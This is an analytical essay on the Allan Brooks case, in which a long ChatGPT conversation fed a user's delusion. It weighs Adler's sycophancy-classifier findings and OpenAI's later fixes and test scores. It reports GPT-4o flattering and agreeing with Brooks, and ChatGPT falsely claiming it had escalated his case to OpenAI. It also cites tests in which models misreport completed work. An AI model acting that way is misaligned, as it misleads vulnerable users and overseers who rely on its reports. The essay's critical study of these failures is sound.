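If the sample was random and all 200 messages were ChatGPT's, the 95% margin of error on a figure of 85% is about 5 percentage points either way (two standard errors, each √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 points). If half of the messages were Brooks's, the margin is about 7 points. Neither margin is large enough to change the findings much. But Zeff doesn't say how Adler picked the messages, and if they came from one stretch at the height of Brooks's belief, the percentages describe only that stretch. Landymore doesn't mention the sample and presents the figures as describing ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general.

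The figure for uniqueness is also more than twice the rate at which chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Brooks's conversation may have been far worse than the average for people who reported harm. Or "affirms the user's uniqueness" may be an easier test to meet, since a reply that calls a question original might count.

### Would the classifiers have singled Brooks out?

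Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." A later Times article by Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis*, is good evidence of the disconnection. It reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

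It is harder to say whether the classifiers would have singled out Brooks if someone had been running them. The 85% score is hard to interpret without the rate in ordinary chats, which the press accounts of Adler's analysis don't give. If GPT-4o showed unwavering agreement in 5% of its replies to ordinary users, Brooks's conversation would have stood out within an hour. If the ordinary rate was 60%, which isn't absurd for a model whose maker had just had to withdraw a sycophantic update, about one in 60 ordinary runs of 20 replies would contain at least 17 flagged replies by chance, and 17 is the number expected in 20 of the replies to Brooks.

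The March study provides some indirect support for Adler's analysis. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people triggered most classifiers rarely or never, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. If the labels for agreement follow the same pattern as those for affection, an extreme user would be easy to identify. They may not, because chatbots agree with users far more often than they call them "sweetie".

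At ChatGPT's scale, even a good detector of delusional spirals could wrongly flag millions of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to an article from Santa Clara University. If one user in a thousand were in a delusional spiral, that would be 800,000 people. A detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 720,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only about one flagged user in twelve would be in a spiral. (All three rates are invented for the example.) For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

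No company will have people read eight million conversations a week, but the harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. If a flag leads only to a suggestion to take a break, or to a more sceptical model writing the next reply, it does very little harm to a novelist who is flagged by mistake while working on a thriller. Locking the account or calling the police would need far better evidence.

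Waiting for a pattern would also reduce false alarms, and Brooks's conversation showed one for weeks. Phang and colleagues grouped the labels for their heavy users by day and fitted a line to see whether each person's rate was rising or falling. OpenAI therefore already had a research method for tracking individual users over time, though it had used the method on voice conversations and Brooks mostly typed.

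That method would need changing for very long chats. Each classifier gave a heavy user's whole conversation a single label, which can't show whether a three-week conversation is getting worse. The classifiers can also check individual messages, but then a conversation counts as positive if any message in it triggers the classifier. Phang and colleagues warn that this can bias the results toward false positives in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in a thousand would have a 99% chance of wrongly flagging a conversation with 5,000 replies. Adler's percentages avoid this problem because they count messages.

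A further step would be to detect a spiral as it happens. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small feasibility study, used Claude Opus 4.1 to check a conversation turn by turn for signs that the user was forming a one-sided relationship with the chatbot. The model reread all the preceding dialogue each time. Brooks's chat contained a million words and 5,000 ChatGPT replies, so checking each reply once this way would mean reading more than two billion words. A practical system would have to use shorter excerpts or check less often.

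The timing of a warning would also matter. A warning on 7 May might have spared Brooks most of what followed, while one on 22 May would have saved him two days. The reported percentages cover the whole sample, so they don't show how early the labels began to accumulate.

Adler's results support using the classifiers to monitor the model more strongly than they support using them to identify individual users. OpenAI could have learned that GPT-4o agreed with people far too readily by running the classifiers on a random sample of conversations and averaging the results. This would not have required deciding whether a particular person was ill, and a few labelling errors would have done little harm. Phang and colleagues designed the classifiers for a similar use. The approach also fits what Adler told Nolan, that companies should specify the behaviour they don't want, measure how often it happens,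 and act on the result. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have found Brooks himself among hundreds of millions of people.

### What Adler recommends

In response to the false reports, Adler recommends that chatbots answer honestly when users ask what they can do. This looks like one of the easier problems, because the company knows which tools it has given a model and can list them in its instructions. The difficulty is getting the model to keep following those instructions after several hundred thousand words of a story in which it can do almost anything.

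Adler recommends addressing the stock replies by giving support teams enough people and resources to handle such reports properly. Zeff points out that OpenAI was planning to put AI at the core of its support. Software may well spot the words "psychological harm" in an email faster than a person would, but Brooks's experience suggests that it also needs a reliable way to pass the email to someone who can act on it.

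Adler also wants companies to use their existing safety classifiers and to nudge users to start new chats more often. OpenAI says it does the latter, and it acknowledges that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. Gemini's assessment on 24 May supports starting fresh. But cross-chat memory could carry the story over, so the nudge would work better if the new chat excluded that memory. The nudge would also have to come early, since the flattery began within hours of the question about pi. Brooks would have had to take the advice while he was enjoying himself.

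His last suggestion is to search users' conversations by concept. A keyword search for "Chronoarithmics" would find Brooks and hardly anyone else. A conceptual search uses AI to match meaning, so it could look for any users who believe they have made a world-changing discovery and must warn the authorities, whatever they call it. It would also return conversations by novelists and real security researchers, and it raises a privacy problem that Phang and colleagues avoided by letting no human read the conversations they classified. But a company could start from a known case, and Brooks had sent OpenAI a description of his and offered it the transcripts.

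## What OpenAI said and changed, from August 2025 on

On 4 August, four days before the Times published Brooks's story, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called these failures rare. The company promised better tools for detecting distress. The same day, it introduced a pop-up that asks users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break and offers a button marked "Keep chatting".

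The reminder addresses how long Brooks spent chatting, but not what ChatGPT was telling him. He believed that the world's encryption was about to fail and that he had to warn people, so he would have had a good reason to press "Keep chatting".

A spokeswoman told the Times that OpenAI was working on getting role play right, which is close to Toner's diagnosis. Altman had gone further, saying that ChatGPT tries to cut such conversations off. Vasan saw no sign of this in the hundreds of pages she read. There could have been an attempt elsewhere in the transcript, but the conversation ran for three weeks, until Gemini's answer ended it.

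### Engagement or retention

Moore had suspected that Lawrence's cliffhangers came from OpenAI optimising ChatGPT for engagement, the time and attention users give it. Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at OpenAI, answered that the company optimises for retention, meaning whether users come back. OpenAI made the same distinction on 4 August, when it wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

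Retention can be high when engagement is low, as with someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe every evening. The distinction is less reassuring in Brooks's case, because he came back day after day, and a count of returning users doesn't separate satisfied users from obsessed ones.

On 23 November 2025 the Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation into how OpenAI had used this measure. The article drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Before the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing how the users responded. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and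 were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised too much, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday to withdraw it.

Vallone may have described the target correctly, but Moore would still have reason to worry. A company that favours the chatbot version people return to can end up with one that flatters them, even if nobody sets out to make conversations longer. But the investigation doesn't show where the cliffhangers came from.

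Brooks was probably talking to GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored in place of HH. The company had described GG as more balanced, and it was less sycophantic than HH. But Altman had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep its gains in maths, science and coding.

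In March, more than a month before Brooks's conversation, Altman and other OpenAI leaders got a stream of puzzling emails from people describing experiences much like his. They felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

OpenAI was still under commercial pressure in October, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

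### Long conversations and signs of distress

GPT-5, the safer version, replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), dated 26 August, claimed that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It also acknowledged that safeguards work less reliably in long conversations, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide before killing himself, sued OpenAI.

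Toner had told the Times much the same. But better safeguards at message 3,000 would have come late for Brooks, because the flattery began on the first evening.

Another example in the same post is closer to Brooks's case. A user says he can drive around the clock because he realised he was invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might treat this as play, or reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The company planned to update GPT-5 so that it would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. Brooks was short of sleep too, but he also needed ChatGPT to question his discovery, which is harder when the false belief is about cryptography than about driving.

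The post also describes how OpenAI's systems escalate conversations to human reviewers when they detect a user planning to harm other people. ChatGPT had promised Brooks a human review because of the distress and harm he himself had suffered, which this process wouldn't have covered.

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as when its system detected acute distress. This would happen whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

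For most of May, Brooks's messages would have looked to such a system like those of someone excited or frightened for the world's banks, and only occasionally distressed about himself. His message that he had lost his mind and needed human help might have triggered a switch. A question about whether the formulas were real probably wouldn't have, though a sceptical answer to it could have helped him more.

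### The October update and its 65 to 80%

OpenAI updated GPT-5 again on 3 October and published results on 27 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that OpenAI cut responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65% for psychosis, mania and related symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians wrote model answers, rated responses or advised on the approach.

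For the area closest to Brooks's case, OpenAI gives three measurements of the same update.

| What OpenAI compared | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging conversations in real traffic, October GPT-5 against August GPT-5 | Not stated | 65% fewer undesired responses |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, October GPT-5 against August GPT-5 | Language models | Acceptable responses up from 27% to 92% |
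| 677 responses to difficult conversations, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Clinicians | 39% fewer undesired responses |

The 65% reduction is relative to the August version of GPT-5, not the model Brooks used. Only the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and they found the smallest improvement, a 39% reduction in bad responses. If the August version gave 25% fewer bad responses than GPT-4o, and the October update removed 65% of the rest, the total reduction should be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The figures come from different sets of conversations, so they needn't agree, but I would put more weight on the 39% for a question about Brooks.

 

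The clinicians also disagreed among themselves fairly often. They gave the same verdict on a response 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The jump from 27% to 92% has a different weakness. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models were handling badly. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly, and almost any successor would look better on the same cases. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

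OpenAI claims over 95% reliability in long conversations, but the chart with that claim concerns requests for suicide and self-harm instructions. The post gives no such figure for delusions. In its sample conversation about a delusion, a terrified user thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the model gently tells him that nothing can do that. Brooks, by contrast, was mostly delighted with his belief, which came with formulas and working code.

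Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer. Kirgis and colleagues measured less delusion reinforcement in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. Vasan's laboratory at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found in October that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. But Vasan told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" there.

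### What the 0.07% counts

In the same October post, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people.

Some people are psychotic or manic in any week, and some of them use ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT made 560,000 people psychotic. OpenAI cautions that its detection method produces false positives and that small changes in measurement can change such low numbers a lot. If the method wrongly flagged only 0.035% of users, half of the 560,000 would be false positives.

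The 0.07% figure could also be too low as a count of people like Brooks. It covers only emergencies, and OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania. The figure would include Brooks under Vasan's reading of his case, but might not under his therapist's. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

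OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o. It published no matching estimate for the spring, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the share had fallen since Brooks's conversation.

### "An earlier version of ChatGPT"

When Nolan asked about Adler's findings, an OpenAI spokesperson answered that Brooks's conversation was with "an earlier version of ChatGPT". The spokesperson said the company had since improved its responses to people in distress by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks.

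OpenAI's statement may be true, but it addresses only part of what Adler found. A new model doesn't fix the support team's stock replies, and the statement doesn't mention ChatGPT's invented reports or the classifiers.

Adler also distrusts the company's figures in general. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University quotes a warning from his newsletter, written before OpenAI released its October results, that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company." The Times published an opinion essay by him on 28 October, the day after the results appeared.

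His warning fits the headline figure of 65 to 80%, since OpenAI could have led with the clinicians' 39%. But the company also published the 39%, the August model's poor result of 27%, and an estimate that led to alarming news stories. It seems fairer to accuse OpenAI of selective emphasis than of concealment. Either way, outsiders need enough access to choose their own comparisons, including one with GPT-4o as it was in May 2025.

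Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

### GPT-4o's retirement and the 2026 tests

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers asked for its conversational style and warmth. A subscriber like Brooks could therefore have gone back to it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Some business and education customers kept it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Developers could still use it through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and that was still true in June 2026.

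The old conversations remain, and newer models continue them. If someone with a GPT-4o history like Brooks's resumed the conversation now, a different model would read Lawrence's praise and write the next reply. The replay tests simulate this situation.

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a forthcoming feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user seems to need support. This might not have helped Brooks if he had named Louis, who thought Brooks could be onto something. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry earlier warning signs into new chats. They are a sensible counterpart to cross-chat memory, but so far OpenAI uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

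Testing has changed more. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI included delusions, psychosis and mania in its standard checks before a release. By May 2026 it was also reporting results from simulated long conversations, in which an artificial user reacts to what the model writes. That is much closer to a delusional spiral than a fixed script. The scores below, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), give the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's mental health policy. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.)

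| Model | Score in the May card | Score in the August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.818 | not included |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | not included |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | not included | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | not included | 0.977 |

GPT-5.1 Instant came out after the October update, yet nearly one in five of its messages broke the policy when the test let conversations unfold, which supports Vasan's reservation. Its successors do far better. The differences among them are too small to be meaningful, since GPT-5.3 Instant's own score dropped from 1.000 to 0.984 between the two cards. A score of 0.981 would still mean about 95 replies that broke the policy in a conversation with 5,000, although the test is deliberately hard and an ordinary conversation should produce fewer.

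The August card also shows that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, scoring 0.901 against 0.967. OpenAI says it saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the new model on real users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three kinds of simulated conversation. According to the card, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed about the same as their predecessors.

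How relevant these scores are to a case like Brooks's depends on what counts as a violation. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health measures only track whether the model broke the company's policy. Brooks's spiral began when ChatGPT told him that his remark about four dimensions was "incredibly insightful." Saying that to a cheerful amateur may not break any mental health policy, but a test for sycophancy might catch it. After HH, OpenAI concluded that it urgently needed such tests, but neither the May nor the August card reports a sycophancy score.

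OpenAI has made some progress on a different failure, ChatGPT's false claims about its own actions, such as that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. OpenAI now tests whether models falsely report that they have completed actions or are still working in the background, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did. The test uses coding tasks, so it is fairly similar to Lawrence's claims to have broken ciphers, but much less similar to a distressed user asking whether anyone at OpenAI has read his messages.
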